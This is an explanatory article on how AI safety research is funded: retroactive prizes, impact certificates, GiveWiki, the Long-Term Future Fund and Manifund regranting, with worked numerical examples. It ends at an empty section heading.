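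The institute hardly depended on the prize, though. Two months after the forecasting tournament ended, Open Philanthropy had recommended grants of $6.3 million for its future research, 84 times the value of the prize. OscarD (2026) argues in *AI safety prizes* that prizes are most useful when nobody can predict who will succeed, because otherwise a funder could pay the obvious candidate in advance. By that standard, a prize for an organisation the funder already supports is mainly an honour, and the $11,000 for an entrant in an open contest is a better use of prize money.

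### Optimism's experiment with many judges

In the programmes above, one person or a small panel decided. Optimism, the blockchain network whose reserve for retroactive payments went mostly unspent, used many judges and far more money. Its first round, in 2021, split $1 million among 58 software projects. The third round offered 30 million of its OP tokens.

In the third round, each voter suggested a sum for any project they had looked at. Optimism took the median suggestion for each project, then scaled the results to fit the money available. Suppose 17 people vote on a project, 14 of them suggest 10,000 OP, and three friends of the developers suggest 100,000. The average is about 25,900 OP, but the median is still 10,000, so the friends' higher suggestions have no effect.

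That protects the fund from a few extreme votes, but the minimum of 17 voters could shut out specialised projects. A tool that 16 experts valued at 100,000 OP each would have received nothing, while a 17th vote of the same size would have earned it the full 100,000. Optimism later tried to fix faults like this by switching first to voting on measurements of use and then to judging small categories of projects.

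AI safety funders can learn more from the voting rules than from the sums. With a single judge like Harms, an obscure paper needs only one careful reader, and a weak paper can't win by campaigning for 17 votes. But if the judge misses a paper or dislikes its approach, nobody else can award it a prize. A panel of three or four specialists, each with their own small budget, would avoid the vote threshold and still give an unusual paper more than one chance. It would also take more staff time, which matters when the average prize is $4,500.

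### Whether the prizes led to any new research

These cases show that funders can find good finished work and pay for it with little paperwork. They are much weaker evidence that the prospect of payment leads people to do research, which was the main reason for an altruistic donor to pay retroactively.

Harms's prizes cover everything done since January 2026, but he announced the fund around the middle of the year, so it can't have prompted work finished before then. The first six prizes came so soon after the announcement that they can hardly have prompted much research either. The September prizes gave researchers a few months to do new work, and the December prizes will give them about half a year.

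The sums are also small for someone deciding whether to start. A 20 per cent chance of $4,500 is worth $900 on average, or two weeks of the living and compute costs that the Manifund applicant budgeted for. The chance to win several times improves the odds a little. Harms said in the summer that he was eager for applications from people who really cared about corrigibility and were not just fitting the word into existing projects. He was complaining about applications in general, but prize money could easily encourage the same relabelling, since redescribing a paper takes much less work than changing its subject.

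When Robert Wiblin interviewed Harms in October 2025, there were essentially no benchmarks, training experiments or papers testing his proposal. Less than a year later, Kahn and Saudek were both preparing to train models on it. However, both had contacted Harms before the fund's first grant round and now have grants, so any results they publish will provide little evidence about the effect of the prizes.

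In a discussion of another alignment prize, one reader argued that if the aim is to make useful safety work more prestigious, it doesn't matter whether the winners were working for the money, as long as everyone trusts the judges to choose the most useful research. Another thought a prize should ideally favour work that would not have happened without it, but couldn't see how to select for that without strange side effects. Entrants would have an obvious reason to say that the prize had motivated their work.

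Harms could learn whether prizes lead people to do research without a grant by following up with the 90 or more people he turned down. They have described projects they want to do, they know that prizes exist, and most have no grant from him that could explain why they went ahead. In a year, he could count how many had done the work without other funding and ask whether the prizes had affected their decision. Some would have done it anyway, and some would flatter him by overstating the prizes' influence, but if almost none had gone ahead, that would suggest that prizes of this size don't replace grants.

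## Impact certificates: selling a share of a future reward

An impact certificate is a tradable claim on any later retroactive payment for a project. Whoever holds it when a funder pays gets the money. A researcher who can't afford to work for months in the hope of that payment could sell the certificate to an investor who expects it to be made, and live on the proceeds while doing the work.

Manifund's *Impact certificates* describes how a researcher can sell shares of a future reward. The researcher publishes a plan and the minimum funding it needs, and investors bid for shares in an auction. If the bids reach the minimum, the researcher takes the money and starts work; otherwise, nobody pays and the project doesn't go ahead. Investors can trade shares with each other as news of the project comes in. Once the work is finished, a foundation or donor who likes the result offers to buy the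 certificate, and the holders divide the payment in proportion to their shares.

All winning bidders pay the same price per share. Suppose a team needs at least $5,000. One investor offers $1,000 at a valuation of $10,000 for the whole certificate, another offers $3,000 at $8,000, and a third offers $2,000 at $6,000. All three buy at the lowest valuation, $6,000, so the first investor gets a sixth of the certificate for $1,000. If a foundation later decides the work was worth $18,000, that investor receives $3,000.

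### From credit to shares

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed certificates of impact before he and Katja Grace ran the Impact Purchase, and the two argued for them in *Why certificates?* (2015). Christiano's original version was as much about credit as about investment. Anyone who did something good could declare that they owned the certificate for it, and people who used the system would treat owning a certificate as equivalent to doing the deed. A philanthropist should then pay as much for the certificate of a malaria vaccine as for developing the vaccine. Investors could finance the vaccine and resell the certificate, but this was only one of many uses he had in mind.

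Christiano also saw that funders could end up paying for research that would have happened anyway. For example, some physicists produce useful results in cosmology as a by-product of other work, and they could sell certificates for those results to people who fund cosmology. He guessed that the system would still be worth having, because it would also reward cheap, useful work that nobody currently bothers to do.

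Later designs mostly dropped the idea of selling all the credit. Astral Codex Ten pointed out that Harvard would not appoint an investor as chair of its biology department for buying the certificate for someone else's discovery. These designs keep the financial claim, which works much like a share in a start-up. Hypercerts, a standard format for such claims, record who did the work, what they did and when, to make it harder to sell the same impact twice on different websites.

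### What the investor has to earn

Suppose an investor pays $15,000 for the whole certificate of a project that has a 20 per cent chance of a $75,000 reward. Like the risk-neutral researcher, the investor only breaks even on average, and loses the full $15,000 four times out of five. Those terms might be acceptable to someone who would have donated the money anyway, but not to anyone looking for a profit.

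To give the investor an average profit of 20 per cent, the reward has to be $90,000. With *c* for the cost, *p* for the chance of success, *r* for the required profit and *s* for the share of the certificate the investor receives:

reward = *c* × (1 + *r*) / (*p* × *s*)

Even $90,000 is far less than the $237,000 that a researcher with $40,000 in savings would need to take the same gamble alone. The investor can accept less because $15,000 can buy a tenth of ten different certificates instead of one whole certificate. The table shows how this helps if each project has a 20 per cent chance of the $90,000 reward and the projects succeed or fail independently.

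| Number of projects, in equal shares | Chance of losing more than half the money |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 10 | 11% |
| 20 | 7% |
| 50 | 2% |
| 100 | 0.1% |

Smaller losses are harder to avoid. An investor with 20 projects still has about a 40% chance of losing money, and an investor with 100 has about a 20% chance. Spreading the money also doesn't protect the investor if all the projects depend on the same foundation and it changes its mind about paying.

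A researcher who sells the whole certificate gets none of the reward, and so has no financial reason to do the work well once paid. Keeping a share gives the researcher a reason, but the funder must then offer a larger reward. If the researcher keeps 20 per cent and the investor wants a 20 per cent profit, the reward must be $18,000 / (0.2 × 0.8) = $112,500. The funder then pays an average of $22,500 per project, of which $4,500 goes to the researcher, compared with $15,000 for an ordinary grant.

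The funder benefits from the extra $7,500 only if the investor is better at choosing projects or saves it a lot of work. With grants, the funder pays $75,000 per success. If investors can find projects with a 30 per cent chance of success, the reward they need also falls to $75,000, so the funder saves money only if their projects succeed more than 1.5 times as often as its own. Astral Codex Ten also pointed out that when everybody can see that a project is good, the first investor to buy the certificate profits without telling the funder anything new. An auction can pass that profit to the researcher, but the funder still pays it.

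### The first round

In March 2023, Astral Codex Ten and Manifold Markets, the prediction-market company that Manifund grew out of, invited people to invest in small forecasting projects by buying impact certificates. Scott Alexander promised to spend at least $20,000 on the certificates six months later. Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini-Grants Update* reports that an anonymous donor offered another $20,000. Investors put $33,220 into 18 projects. Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini-Grants Results*, published that October, lists what each was worth.

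Five judges valued the projects, and Alexander offered to buy each certificate at the median valuation. At those prices only one project made a profit. It was a course on rationality and effective altruism at the University of Maryland, and its investor had paid $300 for the whole certificate. The teacher expected about 10 students and got 60, and the judges valued the course at $7,500. The organisers then raised their offers for two other projects they especially liked, which made three of the 18 projects profitable and brought the total to about $31,000.

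As a group, the investors still lost money. Two founders who had kept about a quarter of their certificates were due $4,324 of the total, so the investors can't have been due more than about $26,800. One of those founders, William Howard, had made a calculator for sizing bets on Manifold. He was due $2,300, and his investors turned $4,000 into $6,900. The Maryland teacher had sold everything for $300, so he was due nothing, though Alexander invited him to ask separately for his expenses.

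The investors' choices were more disappointing than their losses. They put the most money, $8,000, into subsidising bets on the prediction market Polymarket, a project the judges didn't much want. Nobody invested in the Base Rate Times, a website that presents forecasts like a newspaper, because its founder had valued it at $20,000. He built it with his own money, and the judges thought it was worth $6,000. An ordinary grant could have covered his costs without anyone having to agree on a price for the whole project.

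Investors were supposed to predict what the final buyers would value, so Astral Codex Ten called the disagreement "pretty damning" and gave the trial 4 out of 10. An organiser from Manifund, writing on Astral Codex Ten, gave it 6.

The judges also had to make some predictions, which certificates were meant to spare them. Devansh Mehta's project, an impact market for Indian journalism, was unfinished after six months. One judge valued it at $50,000, but the median valuation was $1,000. Alexander offered to let the certificate holders wait for a later valuation, which could be up to $10,000 but would be zero if the project failed.

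### Later rounds and an unanswered question about repayment

Manifund tried several changes in a $16,000 round for the Manifold community, which ran from November 2023 to February 2024. It offered to buy certificates every month, but nobody sold until the end because holders expected a better price then. An automated trader that always quoted a price increased trading, but at prices that were too high, because people who thought a project was overvalued could not bet against it. The best projects had raised nothing from investors. Manifund concluded that a simple prize would have worked just as well. An essay contest with the newsletter ChinaTalk also used certificates but attracted no investors.

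The largest round accompanied the 2024 ACX Grants. Alexander gave $1.35 million directly to 33 projects and let the rejected applicants sell certificates. Twelve of these certificates reached their minimum funding, raising about $50,000 in total. Manifold's *Which ACX Grants 2024 impact certs will meet their minimum funding* lists the first year of AI Safety Tokyo among them. Together, the 12 certificates were valued at about $200,000, so investors bought roughly a quarter and the founders kept the rest. The investors would break even as a group only if the final buyers paid at that same valuation, four times what the projects had raised.

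A third of the money invested came from one donor. When few investors appeared, Manifund recruited 24 volunteers and gave each $500 of his money to invest. The donor added $5,000 to the budget of one volunteer whose comments had impressed him. Most of the volunteers enjoyed it, and they gave the projects useful feedback, but some found the auction extremely confusing and others disliked being asked to seek a profit. Manifund called this part of the round a huge success, but it worked by giving small budgets to thoughtful people, which can be done without certificates.

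The round's five prospective funders, which included future rounds of ACX Grants, were due to consider the certificates in 2025. Alexander warned investors on Astral Codex Ten that he would not buy any certificate he valued at less than half its starting price. In October 2025, he wrote in *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) that he hadn't got to "the impact certificates yet" and would announce them when they happened. He may have meant the 2024 certificates or a new set. Neither he nor Manifund seems to have announced any repayment since, so it is unclear whether the 2024 investors have received anything.

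### GiveWiki's scores

Another group started a platform called Impact Markets, which it renamed AI Safety Impact Markets in July 2023 and GiveWiki that October. The platform began with certificates, but the founders found the legal hurdles too high for themselves and for the certificates' issuers, so they replaced the investors' profits with a score.

Donors registered their gifts on GiveWiki, and evaluators later judged what the projects had achieved. A donor scored well by giving early, or giving a lot, to a project that turned out to be successful. People without time to research projects could then follow the donors with the best records. The founders hoped to introduce credits that people could trade for dollars, but saw this as far in the future.

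By the end of October 2023, about 50 donors with combined budgets of $614,401 had expressed interest in using the recommendations. GiveWiki thought a successful scout would probably redirect less than 10 per cent of that money. GiveWiki completed a third round of evaluations in time for its *The Top AI Safety Bets for 2023* (2023). In December, it was combining the donations of 220 people to 88 projects, and its top three recommendations were FAR.AI, the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance and the Alignment Research Center. GiveWiki had followed the donors with the best records to organisations that a large foundation could easily have found itself.

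The founders struggled to find grantmakers who wanted the service, partly because many of those they knew had lost their funding in late 2022. GiveWiki reopened to causes other than AI safety in April 2024, and the last post listed in its newsletter is from the same month. It is unclear whether GiveWiki still evaluates projects. No one had invested for profit, so there were no investors to repay.

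### Few buyers and awkward laws

Most certificates in the 2024 round had only one or two likely buyers, whereas a listed share usually has thousands. An animal welfare fund, for example, would not buy an AI project's certificate. An investor who correctly predicted that a project would do well could still lose everything if the few likely buyers weren't interested in its subject. There was also little trading before the final payment, so investors couldn't easily sell early. The Corrigibility Research Fund has shown interest in working with investors, but one small fund would not solve these problems.

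American law makes it harder to attract investors who want a profit. A lawyer told Astral Codex Ten that certificates were unregistered securities, which the organisers could legally sell to accredited investors, roughly people earning more than $200,000 a year. The first round accepted only accredited investors. The second was open to anyone, but Astral Codex Ten paid returns in Manifund dollars, which holders could only give to charity. Someone who turned $500 into $1,000 could donate the full $1,000 but keep none of it. Buyers could also claim a tax deduction for their investment, which counted as a donation to Manifund.

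The restriction weakens the financial argument for certificates. An investor who can never spend the winnings isn't personally compensated for the risk of losing money, and is in effect a donor trying to choose well. If investors could spend their winnings, the final buyer would face a different legal problem. Alexander thought the authorities might find it odd for a charity to spend its money rewarding private investors, and he knew of no precedent.

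*What happened to impact markets?*, a 2026 post by a co-founder of Manifund, conceded that the plan to prove the idea through small trials "didn't pan out". Few people can judge early projects well, and at small scale the organising wasn't worth the trouble. When he offered a session on the subject at a conference attended by Christiano and Alexander, nobody signed up. He still considers impact markets the best way known to coordinate philanthropy at scale, and hopes language models will make unusual assets cheaper to price. Manifund plans to publish valuations in pretend dollars next.

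For now he suggests that founders set up ordinary companies. In the comments on *What happened to impact markets*, he explains that a small funder could buy shares early. A large funder could later pay the company a prize for good work, or invest at a higher price and let the early shareholders sell. This needs no new legal instrument, and courts already know how to handle shareholder disputes. It would be a better fit for a team that expects to grow than for one person who needs $15,000 for six months. Much of the field's work also happens in nonprofits, which have no shares to sell.

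Another 2026 post from Manifund, *When you donate can matter more than where*, estimates what such shares might have earned. In 2023, Manifund's regrantors gave the safety research organisation Timaeus $143,000 of the $599,700 it raised. Some of Timaeus's people later helped found Resolution, which received $160 million in 2026. If Timaeus deserves a fifth of the credit, its value grew to $32 million, or 53 times what it had raised, and Manifund's share would be worth $7.6 million. But Resolution presumably needs its $160 million for new research, and nobody has offered to pay Timaeus's funders a similar sum. The calculation also starts from a grant already known to have gone well.

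### Rewarding gambles that could do harm

The main objection to certificates would matter more if the market grew. *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* (Ofer and Cotton-Barratt, 2022) points out that a certificate's price cannot fall below zero, so investors in a project that does great harm lose only what they paid, the same as if it had achieved nothing.

Suppose a researcher wants $15,000 (an invented figure) to build and publish a tool that finds ways around AI models' safeguards, so that companies can fix those weaknesses.

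| Outcome | Chance | Effect on the world | Value of the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies repair the weaknesses | 40% | $75,000 of good | $75,000 |
| Nobody uses the tool | 50% | None | $0 |
| Criminals use it first | 10% | $1 million of harm | $0 |
| Average | | $70,000 of harm | $30,000 |

An investor doubles the $15,000 on average by funding a project that does $70,000 more harm than good. The certificate would be worth just as much if the possible harm were $100 million. The investor may understand the danger and agree with everyone else that the project is a bad idea, and still profit on average from funding it.

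Under attributed impact, which caps a project's reward at what people expected beforehand, the tool's certificate would be worth nothing even if companies made good use of it. But a judge who already knows that the tool turned out well will tend to underestimate how dangerous it was. A founder can also start with a safe project and add a risky part later. Most importantly, the rule works only if every buyer follows it, because the highest bidder sets the price. If investors think there is a 50 per cent chance that some careless philanthropist will pay the full $75,000 for a success, the certificate is still worth $15,000 and they can fund the tool without expecting a loss.

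The organisation running the market can refuse to list dangerous projects. Manifund could do this because it controlled its own website, but someone there would have to predict which projects might cause harm, and predicting outcomes was supposed to be the investors' job. Screening would be much harder in a decentralised market that nobody can shut down, which is one of the designs Ofer and Cotton-Barratt found most worrying. A founder rejected by one market might also find another with looser rules.

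Penalties deal with the zero price directly. One commenter proposed that participants put down a deposit, which the funder would destroy if the project did harm. In the example, the deposit would have to be $150,000, ten times the cost of the research, to wipe out the average profit. Large deposits would exclude researchers without money and discourage some risky but worthwhile projects. Compulsory insurance would instead spread the cost across many people. A fair premium for the tool would be $100,000, which would rightly stop the project. An insurer would still need trusted judges to put a price on harm afterwards, and no insurer could pay for a real catastrophe.

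Short selling, or betting that a price will fall, would not discourage harmful projects. A certificate that has a 10 per cent chance of being worth $1 million and is otherwise worth nothing has a fair price of $100,000, however much damage the project may do. Anyone who sells it short for less than that will lose money on average. Short selling might have corrected the high prices in Manifold's round, but a harmful project's certificate is not necessarily overpriced.

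The team behind Impact Markets replied that prize contests already create similar incentives, and that anyone with money can reward whatever they like. This is true, since a researcher who spends $15,000 of their own money on the tool in the hope of a prize doesn't pay for the harm either. But most researchers can't afford many losing gambles, which limits how many they take for ordinary prizes. Certificates remove that limit by bringing in investors who can afford the losses because they spread their money over a hundred projects.

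The organisers of a market have a similar conflict of interest. They could sell the impact of having created it if it did well, and would lose little if it did harm. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt therefore wanted funders to support work on such markets only in advance.

The trials so far can't show how serious the danger is, because they involved small sums and mostly harmless projects such as courses, podcasts and websites. Investors also knew who the final buyers were. With more buyers, investors could be more confident of selling a good certificate, but it would also be more likely that at least one buyer would pay for a reckless project that happened to turn out well.

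## Pooled funds run by a committee or a single manager

A donor who has no time to compare projects can give to a pooled fund, which collects money from several people and allocates it by a common procedure. The Long-Term Future Fund worked this way from 2017 until August 2026, and was one of the first funders to make small grants to individual safety researchers. According to EA Funds, the group of charitable funds it belonged to, it made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000. A committee of fund managers chose the grants, and donors had no say over individual ones. Most of the managers did safety research or ran organisations and spent a few hours a week on grants.

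### Scores and a moving threshold

The Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023) describes how the fund evaluated applications. It assigned each one to a lead assessor, who weighed its benefits, drawbacks and cost and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores. The fund approved applications whose average score was above a threshold.

When scores are averaged, one manager's strong support can get a grant approved. With a threshold of 2.9, an application scoring 5, 2 and 2 would pass with an average of 3.0, while one with three scores of 2.8 would fail. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) explain in *May 2023 to March 2024* that the fund deliberately leaned towards paying when one manager was very excited and the others were neutral, because projects that everybody mildly likes are less likely to be outstanding. One example is a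 $99,330 grant to a group that maintains websites for the AI safety field. The lead assessor strongly supported it, but two other managers doubted that it met the bar, and some worried that the group was spread too thin over about 15 projects. The grant passed when the managers voted.

The threshold depends on how much money the fund has. Suppose it receives these six invented applications:

| Application | Average score | Cost | Running total |
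|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.8 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| B | 3.3 | $40,000 | $100,000 |
| C | 3.0 | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| D | 2.7 | $80,000 | $230,000 |
| E | 2.4 | $70,000 | $300,000 |
| F | 2.1 | $50,000 | $350,000 |

With $300,000, the fund can pay for A to E, so it sets the threshold just below 2.4. If donations halve, the money runs out after C, and the fund has to raise the threshold to at least 2.7. It then rejects D and E, even though its opinion of them hasn't changed.

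The fund's actual threshold was 2.0 until November 2022, then 2.5 until July 2023, and 2.9 that August. The fund estimated that it needed about $5 million every six months to keep the threshold at 2.5. Money had become scarce after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had been major donors to the same causes. Open Philanthropy, which had supplied about 40 per cent of the fund's money, had also replaced its direct grants with a temporary offer to add $2 to every $1 from other donors. The threshold peaked in about September 2023 and returned to its early 2023 level by the following spring.

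Newcomers were often the first to miss out on funding. A typical borderline applicant was a recent graduate of a leading university who showed some promise but had a research plan that didn't excite the managers. The median such application scored between 2.0 and 2.5, so the fund would have paid for it in October 2022 but rejected it a few months later.

The scores were also less exact than their decimals suggest, because managers mainly tried to judge whether an application would reach the threshold and took less care over those clearly above or below it. A sudden fall in donations could therefore raise the threshold into a range where the scores were rough. One manager guessed that the fund explicitly calculated the expected benefits of only 5 to 20 per cent of grants. Another compared each application with a grant that was only just worth making. If the request was for $60,000 and the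 borderline grant cost $20,000, the manager asked whether funding the request would do more good than three borderline grants.

### What an independent researcher should earn

Many grants paid mainly for people's time, so the fund needed a way to set stipends. Its managers often started from about 70 per cent of what the applicant could earn for similar industry work in the place where they planned to do the research. For someone who could earn $150,000, the starting figure would be about $105,000. If the request was close to that figure, the fund paid what the applicant asked for. Otherwise the manager considered changing the amount, and was more willing to cut a high request than to raise a low one.

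This disadvantaged applicants who asked for less than they could have earned. Robert Miles, who makes popular videos about AI safety, requested a $71,000 stipend. The managers thought he could have earned substantially more elsewhere, but they paid him the amount he requested. Other stipends varied widely. In April 2023 the fund listed $220,000 for a year of Alexander Turner's alignment research and $6,000 for six months of full-time study and research by someone starting a group in Buenos Aires.

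Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, argued that lower stipends would push people into industry, where some could earn more than $400,000 a year for similar research at an AI company. Grants also come without health insurance, an office or much security. Oliver Habryka, another manager, thought self-employed people should get 20 to 40 per cent more than employees to make up for this. By that reckoning, a $105,000 stipend is worth a salary of $75,000 to $87,500. Adding Habryka's allowance would bring the stipend to between $126,000 and $147,000, close to the full industry salary.

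One reader asked why the fund didn't use academic pay as its standard, since most of the people it supported were doing academic sorts of work. Another replied that professors also get prestige and tenure, which a fund can't offer. Computer science professors may also earn far more than the general university pay scale. The fairest standard is probably what the applicant would otherwise earn. A machine-learning engineer may be giving up an industry salary, but someone who would otherwise take a postdoctoral post is not.

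Habryka began to reconsider the size of stipends after FTX collapsed. A million dollars pays ten researchers $100,000 each or 14 researchers about $70,000 each. Lower stipends would therefore help a fund survive a bad year, but he expected to lose many talented people as a result. A reader who worked for a health organisation in Uganda found even the existing stipends difficult to accept, because the $100,000 given to one person for six months of safety research could have treated more than 50,000 patients there.

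### Slow answers and few explanations

Applications to the Long-Term Future Fund rose from 211 in 2020 to 878 in the year to March 2023, and the fund could not keep up. Asya Bergal (2023), its departing chair, took much of the blame in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*. She had replaced three rounds a year with rolling applications, which brought in good projects that other funders missed but gave managers separate deadlines to track all year. The managers generally worked three to ten hours a week, and some worked less. Even nine people working five hours a week each would have had under three hours per application.

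By then the committee seldom worked as a group. A single manager assessed most applications and Bergal then reviewed them, which made her the bottleneck. She described this as a change from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine".

Between January 2022 and April 2023 the median wait was 29 days, but the average over the fund's whole history was 54 days, because a few people waited a very long time. In 2023 the fund also put on hold roughly the weakest 40 per cent of grants that had passed its threshold, and didn't tell everyone affected. One person who applied in April wrote that they had emailed twice in four months without a reply. A manager apologised and sent an explanation.

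After similar complaints, a manager published figures for all of EA Funds. People who had applied in the previous 90 days had a median wait of 20 days, and applicants rated the processing time 4.58 out of 5. But nobody who applied in those 90 days could have waited four months, so the waiting times exclude the worst cases people had complained about. An experienced fundraiser guessed, plausibly, that ordinary foundations take three to six months, but an established charity can usually survive that wait more easily than a researcher living on savings.

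Applicants and donors also wanted to know why the fund made its choices. Bergal had stopped requiring detailed public reports because she thought the managers' time was better spent on finding good grants. Between May 2023 and March 2024 the fund turned down 666 applications. Half an hour of individual feedback on each would have taken 333 hours, or about 15 months of one manager's time at five hours a week. The fund published fictionalised borderline cases instead, most recently in the Long-Term Future Fund's *The Grant Decision Boundary* (2024). These could show a rejected applicant roughly where the threshold lay, but not what was wrong with their own plan.

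A contributor to *Uncommon career advice*, a forum discussion, proposed going back from rolling applications to fixed rounds. After 90 days the fund would close applications and donations, rank the projects and pay for as many as it could afford. It would not have to hold back a good application in case a better one arrived the next week. Applicants would know when to expect an answer and could see how much more money the round had needed. The drawback is that someone with an urgent request might have to wait three months, which rolling applications were partly meant to prevent.

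Haste also affected who got the money. Rebecca Kagan, a former manager, replied to Bergal that managers with so little time relied on their personal networks and on other people's impressions of applicants, so the fund easily found people in the effective altruism movement but tended to miss promising outsiders. Kagan wanted it to hire managers with more time, even if they had less expertise. Bergal was doubtful because, in her experience, weaker evaluators sometimes rejected grants she thought were excellent, and she often had to reread the whole application herself. Another commenter suggested letting junior staff approve low-risk grants alone. Parikh replied that experienced managers sometimes see serious harm in a project that looks merely mediocre to others, so a junior evaluator might not recognise which grants needed a second opinion.

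### Decline and closure

| Period | Applications | Grants paid or approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 211 | 34 | $1.3 million |
| March 2022 to March 2023 | 878 | 263 | $9.1 million |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 825 | 141 | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | no figure | 20 | $1.2 million |

Manifund puts the fund's giving at around $5–6 million a year through 2024, though the Long-Term Future Fund (2023) counted about $10 million for 2022. The 2025 total could still rise a little, since EA Funds sometimes adds grants to its database late. Even so, the fund shrank to a fraction of its former size while the field grew quickly.

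A lack of money probably doesn't explain this, as the fund still had about $3.7 million when it closed, three times what it gave in 2025. Part of the trouble was administrative. EA Funds had only two full-time employees when it merged into the Centre for Effective Altruism in July 2025. *EA Funds and CEA are merging*, an announcement by leaders of both organisations, said they would not process new grant recommendations in June or July.

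In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), Parikh gave several reasons for closing the fund. Other funders now made many small grants for safety research and career changes, and the managers had other work that seemed more valuable. Grants to individuals, companies and projects close to politics also created legal or reputational risks for the Centre and took a disproportionate amount of time. Parikh noticed that he was adjusting which grants he would consider to suit the Centre's operations. He thought the Centre's caution was reasonable but didn't want to work that way.

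The managers kept control of about $2.8 million for existing applicants and other projects, with most of it going through the first round of Lightcone Commons. The remaining $0.9 million or so went to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. One commenter warned that in such a small field, some recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people allocating the money.

Parikh also said the new team didn't take over the old name because he thought the fund's record was mostly a result of particular people's judgement, so donors should judge the new team on its own results. *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, by the donor advisory organisation Giving What We Can, takes the same view. Giving What We Can had evaluated the old fund and decided it could not rely on that evaluation for the new one.

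### The Transformative AI Fund

Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, runs the new fund full time. Most grants will be below $150,000, and individuals can apply at any time. EA Funds expects most grants to achieve little and a few to achieve a great deal. Its main argument for the fund is that safety work needs more new organisations, and that whether a pilot project happens often depends on getting a first $25,000. Independent researchers who don't want to found an organisation are still eligible, but they fit that argument less well.

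The choice of a full-time head reflects a disagreement about what makes a good evaluator. The director of EA Funds wrote in *A brief update on EA Funds, and a recruitment announcement* (2026) that some applicants had waited too long and that every fund needed full-time leadership. Annual fundraising for the group's animal welfare fund had grown from about $3 million to $10 million after it got a full-time head. Parikh thinks people who only make grants lose touch with research and struggle to recognise important ideas that others overlook. Full-time staff are the better way to fix slow replies, but an unusual technical proposal may need a working specialist. A full-time manager can ask specialists to read difficult applications, and Parikh has agreed to advise Lundin.

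It is too early to tell whether applicants are better off. EA Funds declined to promise response times at the launch. On 1 November, Manifund found a stated wait of six to eight weeks and a warning on the form that answers were taking longer than usual. No grants from the new fund were public yet. EA Funds has promised quarterly reports, the first before the end of 2026. When Parikh announced the old fund's closure, he wrote that grants to individuals remain within the new fund's scope, and that he understood EA Funds and the Centre to be working to reduce the legal and administrative friction. But the new fund has the same parent charity as the old one. At the old fund's average grant size, the $0.9 million would pay for about 21 grants.

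### One manager acting quickly

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund also pools several donors' money, but it has no public committee or scoring system. JueYan Zhang, a former hedge fund manager, started it in September 2023, and its staff is equivalent to about one full-time person. Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund* describes a fund that is designed to act quickly and has raised more than $30 million and committed to more than 150 grants. The fund gave an estimated $15 million in 2025, more than 12 times as much as the Long-Term Future Fund.

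A single manager can decide without waiting for a colleague's score or a vote, which matters when a request is urgent. According to Manifund, a $13,000 grant enabled an American PhD student to move to Britain for a temporary job in a government department. Approval two months later might have been useless. Manifund's records also show larger grants, with an average of about $100,000 for each of the 46 projects the fund has supported there.

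Private grants can protect people whose work is sensitive or who don't want to be publicly defined by a small payment. The Long-Term Future Fund also allowed them, but Linchuan Zhang, one of its managers, came to think that some people asked for anonymity only because having a public funding source was a nuisance. That fund left about 11 per cent of its money out of its public reports between January 2022 and April 2023. Much less is public about the Tactical Opportunities Fund, as Manifund's database itemises only 9 per cent of its estimated total.

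Even that total is uncertain. The fund has raised more than $10 million according to Schmidt Sciences' *JueYan Zhang* and more than $30 million according to the fund's own description, while Manifund's database estimates that it has given $47 million. The lower figures are probably out of date. Existing donors may receive private reports, but prospective donors cannot check from public information how often the grants succeed or whether they go mainly to people the manager already knows. If JueYan Zhang stopped running the fund, donors would also have little evidence for judging a replacement.

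Applicants know even less, because the fund has no open application and its website showed only "Coming Soon" on 1 November. Manifund advises researchers to post a public proposal on its platform, where JueYan Zhang may see it. Researchers whom the fund overlooks receive no answer, whereas applicants to the Long-Term Future Fund received slow ones.

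## Regranting and public project listings

Manifund divides donors' money among a dozen or more regrantors, each of whom can approve a grant alone. It also lets anyone publish a proposal for regrantors and other donors to support. The model came from the FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by the founders of the failed cryptocurrency exchange. The fund distributed about $100 million through its programme in six months. Manifund started its version in 2023 with 14 regrantors and about $2 million, of which $1.5 million came from one anonymous donor.

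### From donor to researcher

A donor gives money to Manifund's charity, so the gift can be tax-deductible or come from a donor-advised fund. The donor can then choose a listed project themselves, nominate a new regrantor, add the money to the budget of a regrantor they trust, or let Manifund divide it among the regrantors. Manifund (2025) asks large donors for an extra 5 per cent towards its running costs, so someone who wants regrantors to have $100,000 gives $105,000.

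Researchers publish a plan with a minimum and a target sum. The minimum should be the least that would let the project go ahead. On grantmaking.ai, a newer site that also pays its grants through Manifund, one person with a full-time job commented that $5,000 would be useless because they needed enough to resign. Someone replied by suggesting a minimum of, say, $30,000 for six months. The commenter would then receive either nothing or enough to leave the job.

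Gavin Leech, who co-founded the research firm Arb, used such a listing to raise money for a survey of AI safety research. *Reviewing AI safety regranting* (Richardson, 2025) reports that he asked for $8,000 for a basic version and up to $17,000 for a fuller one. The regrantors Neel Nanda and Ryan Kidd quickly gave $9,000. An Open Philanthropy employee noticed the proposal in a forum post, which led to another $5,000, and other donors gave $12,000. The total was $26,000, which was $9,000 more than the most Leech had asked for. He published the survey in December 2024 without the glossy report for policymakers planned for the fuller version. He put the surplus towards the next edition.

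Regrantors publish their reasons for each grant. Manifund then checks that the project is genuine, legal and consistent with Manifund's charitable mission, and pays the money into the recipient's account on the site, ready to withdraw. The check is mostly legal, since the regrantor has already judged the project's quality, but it can still delay a grant. One applicant wanted to organise a campaign for a moratorium on AI development, and she opened a separate fundraiser while Manifund worked out how much political advocacy its charity could fund.

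In urgent cases, money can reach a researcher's bank account less than a week after a Manifund regrantor recommends the grant. The Long-Term Future Fund's median wait was about a month, but that was measured from the application. The Manifund figure excludes the time needed to find a willing regrantor, which may be much longer than the payment takes.

### Choosing the regrantors

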